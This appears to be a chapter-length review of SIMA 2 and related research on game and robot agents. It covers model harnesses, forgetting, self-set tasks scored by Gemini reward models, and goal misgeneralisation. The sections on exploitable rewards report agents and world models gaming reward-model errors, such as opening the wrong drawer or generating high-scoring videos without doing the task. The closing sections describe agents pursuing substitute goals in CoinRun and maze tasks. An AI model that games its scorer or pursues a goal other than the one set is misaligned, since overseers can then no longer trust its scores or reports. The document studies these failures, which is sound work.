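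Zhao and colleagues recovered most of this loss by changing only the model's harness, the software that determines what a model sees and how its output becomes action. Their harness, AutoPILOT, lets the model write a short Python program that reads the screen and keeps playing for up to two minutes, acting about every 0.4 seconds. In the shooting game Praxis Fighter X, the model lost three times, then won with a program that located its ship and the enemy bullets by colour, dodged and fired. The table compares AutoPILOT with VISTA, a harness that allows one action per reply. AFK-Bench is a set of 120 browser games that Zhao and colleagues built.

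| Games | Harness | Success, clock paused | Success, clock running |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameWorld | VISTA | 84.1% | 42.9% |
| GameWorld | AutoPILOT | 82.9% | 80.0% |
| AFK-Bench, all games | VISTA | 56.1% | 38.3% |
| AFK-Bench, all games | AutoPILOT | 73.1% | 68.6% |
| AFK-Bench, games that punish inaction | VISTA | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| AFK-Bench, games that punish inaction | AutoPILOT | 73.3% | 62.5% |

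Part of AutoPILOT's lead comes from the budget of 100 replies per episode, which limits VISTA to 100 actions even when the clock is paused. Finding objects by colour is also much easier in a simple browser game than in a forest in Valheim, where the light and the viewpoint keep changing. The comparison still shows that a model can output the right action in a game and lose because it can't act in time.

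Fine motor control is a separate difficulty, even when models don't have to act in real time. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) paused the simulator between replies and asked language models to move a robot arm in kitchen scenes, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The model specified how the robot's hand should move, then received new images and gripper readings. No model completed more than 5.5% of the tasks, although newer ones more often reached the right object and grasped it. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. Doing so in real time would take about 83 commands a second, and the models produced fewer than one every two seconds.

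Berman and colleagues then gave the models a four-legged robot with a pretrained walking controller, so the models only had to set the speed and direction, using images from the robot's camera. This made partial success possible, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks. Poor understanding of space still limited the models, which had trouble remembering where things were and keeping track of their own position.

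Understanding was probably not the main obstacle for the Gemini models the SIMA Team tested, at least on simple tasks. SIMA 2 succeeded with the ripe-tomato instruction and the suction tool in The Gunk using knowledge that must largely have been in Flash-Lite already. The Gemini 4 Argon agents finished Minecraft without ever having to aim a mouse.

### Robots controlled by general-purpose models

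In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised every task in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

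The results varied widely by task. Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes across all the models, and no model ended an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. Models did well when the hard part was working out the answer, and badly when an object was slippery, soft or awkward to place.

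The models worked through coding-agent software that let them write and run programs, so the 61% measures the model together with its programs and the robot's control system. It doesn't show that a language model can balance 29 joints by issuing each command itself, or that it can react in time while the world keeps moving. In July, Berman and colleagues had found that frontier models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy for the low-level physics.

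*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gives more detail about what such a model needs, using 12 sets of robot tasks with the model's weights fixed. Astra did worse when it had to set joint angles than when it could specify where the robot's hand should go. On four humanoid tasks, it succeeded 70.8% of the time without demonstrations and 90.8% after it had studied recorded demonstrations and written itself notes and code. In LMAct, by contrast, hundreds of demonstrations made little difference to most models. Astra's gain shrank, however, when the test tasks differed from the demonstrated ones.

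Extra attempts helped even more than demonstrations on some tasks. With ten times the usual limit on actions, Astra's success rate on a set of precise two-handed tasks roughly tripled, to 81.9%, because it could see that an action had failed and try again. The limit applied only to actions, so Astra had unlimited time to think. Real robots did not allow the same freedom, since a failed attempt can damage something and there may not be time to think. In a prototype test with a running clock, Astra's observations were sometimes out of date by the time it acted. It also lost track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator door open.

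General-purpose models now compete with systems built for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot controllers, but notes that robots remain slow and most real-robot tasks are still unsolved. In another simulated comparison, reported in 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, four leading models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all trailed the specialised policy Paimon at physical tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

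The SIMA Team's conclusion still holds for the models they tested but no longer for language models in general, because models without robot-specific fine-tuning can now complete many tasks in 3D simulations. A model that takes seconds to reply still can't do fast, precise control by itself, and even with unlimited time it controls a body poorly through joint-level commands.

The newer results also don't prove that text and pictures alone can teach a model to act. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, OpenAI promoted the first GPT-6 Astra as much better than earlier models at operating computers, and demonstrated it building 3D models of a house and a car transmission. If OpenAI trained it on such work, that training may have taught it a good deal about space and the effects of its actions. The most direct check would be to run a 2026 model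 through SIMA 2's tests in real time, with a keyboard and mouse.

### What learning to act cost SIMA 2

Training on gameplay made Gemini worse at other tasks. The SIMA Team measured this with LiveCodeBench for programming, problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's score.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
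|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These losses are relative, so a model that had scored 60 on AIME would fall to about 45 after fine-tuning and recover to about 51 after reinforcement learning. The SIMA Team call the regression minor and state that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss, but the programming loss roughly doubled at that stage, while mathematics partly recovered. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a single AIME paper has only 15 questions. The losses matter little to someone who wants a companion in a survival game, but they matter more if the tests reflect the general reasoning that Gemini was supposed to bring to the agent.

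Such losses are a mild case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones. It happens because the same weights serve both. Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the model's error on its original kind of data and $L_{\text{game}}$ its error on gameplay. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in the space of weights in which an error rises fastest, so training moves the weights a small step $\eta$ the opposite way. A step that trains only on gameplay changes the old error by approximately

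$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{game}}.$$

When the two gradients point in conflicting directions, their dot product is negative and the old error rises. Training on gameplay alone doesn't correct this. Key presses and mouse movements differ greatly from the text and images Gemini learned from, which makes conflict more likely. *SIMA 2* cites robot studies in which training only on actions entirely removed a model's ability to hold a conversation.

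The SIMA Team therefore mixed the original kind of data into the fine-tuning. If gameplay has weight $\alpha$ in the mixture, the change becomes

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\Big[\alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{game}}+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\Big].$$

The second term in the brackets is never negative, so it can only lower the old error. It is small at first because the pretrained model already does well on the old data. As the weights drift and the old error grows, the term usually grows too and pulls the weights back. Training then tends to settle on a compromise between the two kinds of data, so the model forgets less but still forgets some.

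The SIMA Team describe the mixture as crucial but report no scores for an agent trained without it, so the size of its benefit is unknown. SIMA 2 also writes its actions as text, which may help by keeping the new outputs closer to what the model already produced.

### Gemini Pro gives the instructions

Developers can also avoid forgetting by leaving the strongest language model unchanged and having it direct a second model that has learned to act. For example, the SIMA Team had Gemini Pro send SIMA 2 written instructions and keep a running summary. Pro is never trained on key presses, so it keeps all of its abilities. The team can also replace it with a newer Gemini model without retraining SIMA 2.

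One demonstration shows what each of the two models does. A user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you", then told the agent to go right, and it went left. It stayed on the ground when told to jump and opened the inventory when told to close it. When the user asked for the item with the lowest key number, it equipped the one with the highest. SIMA 2 can generally follow instructions by itself, but it relates them to the immediate task rather than to something the user said earlier. Here Pro could keep the rule in its summary and turn "go right" into "go left", which SIMA 2 could already carry out.

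In another demonstration, the pair played a guessing game in which the user thought of an object in the environment, and the agent explored and asked questions until it identified the object. The user's answers contained no commands, so the agent had to choose where to go and what to ask. The SIMA Team does not report a comparison with Pro directing a simpler controller.

The division suggests that pretraining on language supplies much of what the agent needs to interpret a request, remember a rule and choose the next step. Through practice, the agent learns which sequence of key presses carries out an instruction like "go left", and how to time them. The results for the untrained Gemini models fit this account well. Pro understood enough to direct another agent, but completed only 7.0% of tasks when it had to work the controls itself.

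Robot experiments show that the two layers don't always work well together. Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a pretrained vision-language-action model, which proposed the arm's movements. The combination usually did worse than the action model alone, because the supervisor sometimes overruled good movements. Early supervisors lost most of the action model's performance. The best recent ones nearly matched the action model alone, and they improved results on tasks it could not do by itself. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra reviewed and corrected the proposals of a similar action model before the robot carried them out. This worked substantially better than having Astra control the robot alone, but frequent reviews were expensive.

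Knowledge can also make up for missing practice. AutoPILOT's model had no trained reflexes for Praxis Fighter X, but it could program well enough to write some as code. In the comparison that 华尔街见闻 describes, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. After the testers added a hint about gripping the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands, so the earlier failure was apparently not due to a lack of physical skill.

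## How does SIMA 2 set its own tasks and score its own attempts?

SIMA 2 learned to play from human recordings, then practised tasks that mostly came from people and that programs could check. A game that DeepMind has not prepared has neither the recordings nor the tasks. The SIMA Team therefore added two more Gemini models to let the agent practise in such games, one that proposes tasks and one that scores videos of the attempts. SIMA 2 improved this way in ASKA and in worlds generated by Genie 3. In two of the three experiments, however, the model that gave the rewards also measured the improvement, and similar reward models for robots make errors that training can exploit. The other experiment is better evidence of real improvement, because ASKA's own rules determined how far the agent could get.

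### Putting out a campfire

"Extinguish the campfire" is one of the ASKA tasks in *SIMA 2*. Suppose the character is standing a few steps from a burning fire. The first Gemini model, called the task setter, has a prompt that asks for instructions the agent can probably carry out from the current state of the game. It proposes putting out the fire. (People wrote this particular task in advance for an experiment with a fixed list, but the task setter produces instructions of the same kind.)

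SIMA 2 then attempts the task. It can recognise a campfire in ASKA without having trained in that game, but it doesn't know how to put one out there. Its attempts differ because it chooses actions according to probabilities. It might walk up to the fire and stop on one attempt, and on another wander about, try several keys and put the fire out by luck.

The second Gemini model, the reward model, rates the video of each attempt from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. In this invented example, stopping beside the fire might score 30, putting it out after some wandering 65, and walking straight over and putting it out 90. The team trains the agent on a dataset of the scored attempts, and the improved agent then produces the next round of attempts.

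The task setter runs alongside the game, so it can change the instruction as the situation changes. It can also use the agent's evaluation results to propose more tasks that exercise weak skills. The team can steer practice towards crafting or building by rewriting the task setter's prompt.

People are still involved in this loop, since SIMA 2 starts it with what it learned from human play in other games, and human judgements shaped the rubric. The SIMA Team says it trained only the agent, so the task setter and the reward model don't improve along with it. If the reward model can't tell two buildings apart on video, practice can't reliably teach the agent to go to the right one.

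### Fitting the rubric to human preferences

DeepMind had asked people to watch pairs of attempts at the same task and choose the one that carried out the instruction better. The SIMA Team used a small set of such pairs to adjust the rubric prompt, so that Gemini's scores would match people's choices. If $R(\tau,g)$ is the score for attempt $\tau$ at instruction $g$, and people preferred $\tau^+_k$ to $\tau^-_k$ in pair $k$, a natural measure of the match is the share of the $n$ pairs that Gemini puts in the same order,

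$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[R(\tau^+_k,g_k)>R(\tau^-_k,g_k)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *SIMA 2* gives neither the number of pairs nor how well the final scores matched them.

The rubric defines a score of 50 or more as success. The preference pairs could not have set this threshold, because they only rank attempts against each other. If Gemini gave the three campfire attempts 10, 20 and 40 instead of 30, 65 and 90, their ranking would be the same, but none would count as a success. The meaning of 50 therefore depends on the rubric's wording and how Gemini applies it.

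DeepMind had also collected yes-or-no judgements of success. It could have used them to measure how often people agree that an attempt scoring just over 50 succeeded, but it reports no such check. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) addresses the boundary between success and failure more directly, for robots. Before training the robot's policy, its method optimises the wording of the instruction so that a vision-language model better predicts success on a small set of demonstrations.

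### What the paper leaves open about training

*SIMA 2* states that training on the scored attempts improves the agent, but not what the training algorithm does with a score. One simple possibility is to imitate every attempt that counts as a success, which means maximising

$$\sum_{i:\,R_i\ge 50}\ \sum_t \log \pi(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t},g_i),$$

where $R_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $h_{i,t}$ is the recent history at step $t$. This is behavioural cloning on the agent's own best work. Another possibility is a basic form of reinforcement learning, in which each attempt's gradient has the weight $R_i-b$, where $b$ is the average score for the task.

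Imitation would discard the campfire attempt that scored 30 and copy the other two equally. The second method would subtract the average, about 62, from each score, giving weights of roughly −32, +3 and +28. Training would then make the first attempt less likely, barely change the probability of the second and strongly favour the third.

The choice matters most for tasks the agent can't yet do. If every attempt scores below 50, the imitation method gives the agent nothing to learn from, while the second method can still favour an attempt that scored 35 over one that scored 10. The choice also affects how hard training pushes the agent towards high scores, and so how much the agent might exploit the scorer's mistakes. The paper also does not state how many attempts each round used, or whether the team mixed in other data to limit forgetting.

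### Practising a fixed list of tasks

In the first ASKA experiment, the team left out the task setter and had the agent practise a fixed list of tasks, because with a changing list, a rise in the average score might only mean that the tasks had become easier. The tasks included picking up sticks, sleeping in the shelter, going closer to the raw food silo and opening the workshop hut's menu. For comparison, the team collected attempts from people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

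At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated rounds of practice it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score passed that of the human attempts. It also learned to find a rain collector, an object it had not recognised before, and to put out a campfire.

These examples are evidence that the agent learned something real, but the scores make this look more certain than it is. The same reward model scored both the training attempts and the attempts used to measure progress, so an agent that had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would also appear to improve. Passing the human average is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the rubric penalises unnecessary actions and the agent, unlike the human players, had many rounds of training to remove them. A person who looks around on the way to the silo may lose points for something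 that hardly matters.

The rubric may also have become less reliable as training went on. The team had matched it to human preferences on a small set of recorded attempts, and with practice the agent can develop behaviour unlike anything in that set.

The automatic ASKA tests that DeepMind had used to compare SIMA 2 with the first SIMA agent could have provided an independent check. The SIMA Team don't report how the agent did on those tests after practice, or any human ratings of it. The team also measured the agent on the same tasks it had practised, so this experiment shows how well practice works on a given task but not whether it improves performance on others.

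### Building a shelter

The second experiment used the whole loop. The SIMA Team prompted the task setter to concentrate on skills needed to progress in ASKA, including gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. The task setter also received the agent's scores, so it could return to the agent's weaker skills. ASKA's crafting menu is very different from the menus in SIMA 2's training games, and the agent struggled with it until the task setter gave it focused practice.

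A person tested the agent by trying to lead it, with instructions, through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence in which players unlock new things to make. The team's chart of this tree shows only what is needed to summon a first villager, a central part of the game. After practice, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 or the first SIMA, and built a shelter within an hour.

This is stronger evidence than the reward model's scores, because a player can't build a shelter in ASKA without the necessary materials and menu choices, even if the video looks like progress. The agent had also never trained on human play in ASKA, so it must have learned the additional skills through practice.

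The person still did the planning, so the result shows that the agent could carry out the steps in order, but not that it could work out which step came next. A patient instructor can also help an agent succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller ones. *SIMA 2* doesn't report how many times the team ran the test, or whether the instructor knew which agent was playing. These details could affect the size of the improvement, though they probably don't explain all of it.

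### Mistakes that training can exploit

Even a fairly accurate reward model can supply poor training data when success is rare. Suppose it passes 90% of successful attempts and wrongly passes 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten, passed successes and passed failures each make up 9% of all attempts, so half of the attempts the model passes are failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, that share falls to one in ten.

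Scattered errors of this kind mostly slow learning down, but errors that favour a particular behaviour are more dangerous because training can reinforce that behaviour. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Gemini model for robotics that is meant to be good at judging progress. When rating attempts to pull out a drawer, it gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that never got hold of the handle and left the drawer shut, but only 2 to a robot that opened it. It also gave full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the robot was still holding the monkey in the air. According to *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), vision-language reward models can also give the same attempt contradictory rewards when the instruction is reworded. A task setter that writes its own instructions could run into this often.

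*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiments on exploitation. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. The simulator tracked which drawer had moved, so they could measure what the robot did without relying on the reward model. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot opened the upper drawer and failed the task. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

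| Source of reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer, a vision-language reward model | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another such model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer watching only the success rate would have thought training with Robometer was going well. The problem also appeared on a real robot, where wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's signal.

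Checking the reward model's accuracy in advance would not have revealed the problem either. If one picks a success and a failure at random, Robometer gives the success the higher score about 85% of the time. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, this falls to 54%, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average,

$$A=\lambda A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)A_{\text{other}},$$

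where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, here about 17%. The other failures were easy to recognise, with an accuracy above 90%, and they hid the poor result. Gemini's agreement with human preferences has the same weakness, since it too is a share of pairs in the right order. If most of the pairs contrasted a good attempt with an obviously bad one, a high level of agreement would reveal little about near misses.

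Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy under such a penalty gives attempt $\tau$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its reward and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Under weak optimisation, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Both successes and wrong-drawer failures were far above average because most attempts achieved nothing, so training increased both. It didn't have to prefer the wrong drawer to the right one. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most. If wrong-object failures hold those, they can displace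 successes, and in two of the simpler training runs success did fall.

SIMA 2 began its practice in ASKA in a similar position, with low scores on most tasks. Several tasks named a particular building or object. If told to go to the raw food silo, an agent that walked straight to a different building would look much more successful than one that wandered around, and a lenient reward model might reinforce going to the wrong building. Nothing in *SIMA 2* indicates that this happened, but the scores in the first experiment could not have revealed it.

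DeepMind could check for such errors with fairly little effort. Luo and colleagues propose labelling the agent's attempts before training starts, then comparing the average reward for wrong-object failures with the average reward for the attempts they could replace. Using this comparison, they correctly predicted the direction of the result in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training the robot. The check needed between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for people to label by hand, whereas a single training run used 5,040.

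Their remedy was to return every object not named in the instruction to its original position, render the scene again and use Robometer to score the new images. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have done nothing, and the rise in wrong-object failures disappeared. This would be harder to do in commercial games, because agent developers generally don't have this kind of access to a game's internal state.

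### Pretrained judgement in place of predicates

*SIMA 2* presents its loop as an answer to two questions that reinforcement learning research had largely avoided: which task an agent should pursue and how to measure its progress. In XLand, people answered both in advance by writing predicates that the simulator could check exactly. Those predicates did not cover "extinguish the campfire", and adding it would have required new code. A Gemini reward model can score almost any written instruction, but its scores are sometimes wrong.

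DeepMind took the idea of rewards from pretrained models partly from *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023). *SIMA 2* places it among methods that compare an encoded goal with an encoded image. In the simplest form, one network turns the image $o$ into a list of numbers $f(o)$, another turns the goal $g$ into a list $h(g)$, and the reward is their similarity,

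$$r(o,g)=\frac{f(o)\cdot h(g)}{\lVert f(o)\rVert\,\lVert h(g)\rVert}.$$

One image is often not enough to score an attempt, however. A picture of a cold campfire doesn't show whether the agent put it out or found it that way. Gemini rates the whole video, so it can take that into account.

Other researchers trained vision-language models specifically to judge attempts. According to *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), early projects fine-tuned them to recognise completed tasks, and more recent ones trained them to estimate progress during a task, which usually requires large robot datasets. That paper returns to judging only success or failure, and prompts a model with fixed weights to do it. The SIMA Team also used a prompt, but asked for a graded score.

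One predecessor of the task setter is *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), which used pretrained models to choose tasks that are new, interesting and just within the agent's reach. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to environments written as program code, and the SIMA Team cite it for the idea of a universal reward function, which can score any possible task. Jeff Clune, a coauthor of both papers, is also a member of the SIMA Team.

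XLand's generator tested each candidate task on the agent, whereas SIMA 2's task setter, a Gemini model, predicts which tasks will be suitable. This requires much less play, but the model may misjudge what this particular agent can do. Giving it the agent's scores partly corrects for that, although those scores come from another Gemini model.

The task setter can also choose tasks that are useful to learn, whereas XLand's filter did not distinguish between useful and pointless tasks of the same difficulty. Gemini has general information about survival games, including that players need wood, tools and somewhere to sleep, and a prompt about game progression is enough to make it use this information when proposing tasks. Reinforcement learning in SIMA 2 is therefore very different from reinforcement learning from scratch, because pretrained knowledge shapes the tasks and the rewards as well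 as the policy.

Because Gemini fills all three roles, the models may share misconceptions. If the agent and the reward model both mistake one kind of hut for another, the agent will go to the wrong hut and still receive a high score. A scorer from a different model family, or occasional human checks, would make such errors easier to find.

### Practising in generated worlds

The third experiment replaced the game with worlds generated by Genie 3. The SIMA Team had the agent practise in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also beat the original SIMA 2 on most of the tasks in natural scenes.

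This is evidence of transfer between places that look quite different. But the scores may not reflect real improvement, because habits that exploit the reward model could transfer too. For example, an agent might learn to stop with any likely object in the middle of the screen, which would work as well in a forest as in a street. The controls and the type of task also stayed the same; nearly all the tasks involved finding the way to something.

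Genie worlds have no equivalent of ASKA's technology tree. Genie 3 also doesn't keep a record of where each object is, as a conventional game does, so it can make mistakes about the world in addition to the reward model's mistakes about the agent. The world at least isn't designed to help the agent succeed. TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* reported that when Google tested Genie 3 with an earlier SIMA agent, the company explained that the model "is not aware of the agent's goal" and only simulates the results of the agent's actions.

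Training the world model itself against a general-purpose scorer carries a more direct risk. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes models that learned to generate high-scoring videos in which the task had not really been done. SIMA 2 could not raise its score this way, because it controlled only the keyboard and mouse, and the SIMA Team report no changes to the world model, Genie 3, during the experiment.

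The SIMA Team call their result the first preliminary example of an agent learning inside a universal world model, one that can generate any kind of environment. Clune proposed in 2019 that such a model could give an agent an endless supply of new things to learn. The experiment is far from providing that supply, since it covers only one type of task and one split between towns and nature, but it shows that an agent can practise in an environment that no one has programmed.

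Google DeepMind released Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 and does not appear to have reported training an agent in it. Its page about the model lists worlds "where agents – like SIMA – can learn new skills" among future applications. The page also describes an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions. 喻 (2026) reports in *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局* that Genie 4 showed the humanoid robot Apollo playing a board game in the demonstration. Genie 4 generated the robot's movements along with the rest of the scene, so there was no separate policy to learn from the experience.

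Genie 4's limits would also restrict what an agent could practise. Google DeepMind puts continuous interaction at around a minute, while 喻 reports that scenes stay consistent for about two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. Either is enough time to find a mushroom, but the agent in ASKA had up to an hour to build its shelter. Objects in Genie 4 can also change or drift, especially in longer simulations. If the task were to put out a campfire, the fire might disappear while the agent was elsewhere, and a reward model that was given only the end of the video could count that as a success.

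## Do these agents pursue the goal they are given?

SIMA 2 completes about two-thirds of its tasks in familiar games, but that doesn't show whether it would have acted differently in the same scene if given another instruction. The first SIMA agent clearly used its instructions, because a version trained without them did far worse. The main results in *SIMA 2* include no such comparison. In studies of other systems, some agents trained from nothing learned goals that matched the reward only in training. Pretrained language knowledge should make such errors less likely, but robot models that have it often repeat a familiar task after researchers change the instruction.

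### Three ways to reach a campfire

Suppose an agent is told to "go to the campfire" and walks to the fire. It may have followed the instruction. It may instead have responded to the scene alone, as with the carrot, the knife and the cutting board, because players who see a fire at night usually walk up to it. Or it may have learned a different goal that matched the instruction throughout training, such as going to the brightest object in view.

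A mistaken goal of this kind is hard to detect. An agent might have learned to go to the brightest object when it is told "campfire". It would behave differently without the instruction, so it would seem to understand it. The error would show only in a scene with something brighter than the fire, such as a lantern. If the agent then skilfully reaches the lantern, this is goal misgeneralisation, whereas if it gets stuck against a tree, its skills have failed to generalise.

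Giving several instructions from the same starting state shows whether an agent merely does what the scene invites. Suppose a scene allows $k$ tasks and the tester sets each of them equally often. An agent that ignores the instruction does task $i$ with the same probability $q_i$ whatever the tester asks for, so its average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i\ \le\ \frac{1}{k}.$$

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) built a robot test around this limit. The limit holds only if the agent can't complete several of the tasks in one attempt, because otherwise it could pass by doing them all in turn. Abi Raad and colleagues guarded against this in many of SIMA's research tasks by adding distractor objects that the agent must not touch.

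DeepMind has described more of these tests than it has published separate results for:

| Test | What it can reveal | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction (SIMA) | Whether typical play is enough to succeed | Separate scores for each environment |
| Several instructions from one state (SIMA) | Whether the agent does what the scene invites | No separate score |
| Distractors that end the episode (SIMA) | Whether the agent singles out the named object | No separate score |
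| New goal partway through (XLand agents, SIMA) | Whether the agent drops its old goal | Separate result for the XLand agents only |
| Success message must stay on screen (SIMA 2) | Whether the agent succeeded by accident | No separate score |
| Limit on actions after finishing (SIMA 2) | Whether the agent recognises that it has finished | No separate score |

The tests without separate scores still count towards the overall success rates, but those rates don't show why an agent failed. An agent that always picks up the wrong object and one that never reaches any object would both score zero, though only the first has a problem with its goal. Abi Raad and colleagues say that, ideally, several different instructions could be given from the same state, but they don't state how many of their 1,485 tasks allowed this.

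SIMA 2's limit on further actions helps distinguish following an instruction from acting from habit. An agent that chops wood whenever it sees trees will keep chopping after it has gathered what the user asked for, while one that treats the instruction as something it can finish will stop. However, SIMA 2's training included examples of stopping, so it may have learned to pause after certain events. Stopping also doesn't show that the agent had the right goal, since it could stop beside the lantern in the same way.

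Most of these tests take place in worlds where the agent has trained, and where an agent pursuing the wrong goal may still succeed. Held-out games such as ASKA are more informative because they remove some of the coincidences that let a wrong goal produce the right behavior. Even there, a low score could mean either that the agent lacked the skill or that it pursued a different goal. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent often failed because it explored poorly, which could have either cause.

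### A coin at the end of the level

Researchers have separated skills from goals more cleanly in simpler games. In CoinRun, a 2D platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

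The reward in CoinRun was correct, unlike in the wrong-drawer errors that Luo and colleagues found, where the reward model gave high scores to near misses. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it.

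In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tested their agent with an invisible coin. The agent's score barely changed, which suggests that it had been collecting coins by running into them on its way to the right. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were.

Even when an agent clearly has the wrong goal, it can be hard to tell what its goal is. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether or not there was a coin made no discernible difference. So two parts of the same agent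 had learned different substitutes for the coin.

Other experiments showed that the substitute goal can be a color as well as a place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward doesn't determine which choice is right, because every target in training was both yellow and a line. In another maze, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position slightly during training did not solve this, and the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

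Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test for telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first treats the path as produced by an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and the second as produced by a mechanical rule $d$. The weights $\eta$ give the prior plausibility of each reward or rule. If the agent earns little reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two, it is pursuing the wrong goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so it would be hard to apply to a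 commercial game.

### Following the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues describe a similar failure in a 3D agent that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning, without human data. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, the agent sometimes had a partner that knew the order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

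At test time, Shah and colleagues gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent kept following, collected one penalty after another, and scored far below a policy that moved at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. That failure is less harmful than capably pursuing the wrong goal, because an agent that gets stuck avoids the penalties.

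The Adaptive Agent does change course after failures, because its training tasks had dead ends that required it to. The agent in the sphere task, however, had never met a partner that led it wrong, so its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners. *CoinRun* (2023) describes another remedy, in which an agent kept learning in the test levels without reward information and came to pursue the coin. This requires access to the new situation, which developers may not have before release.

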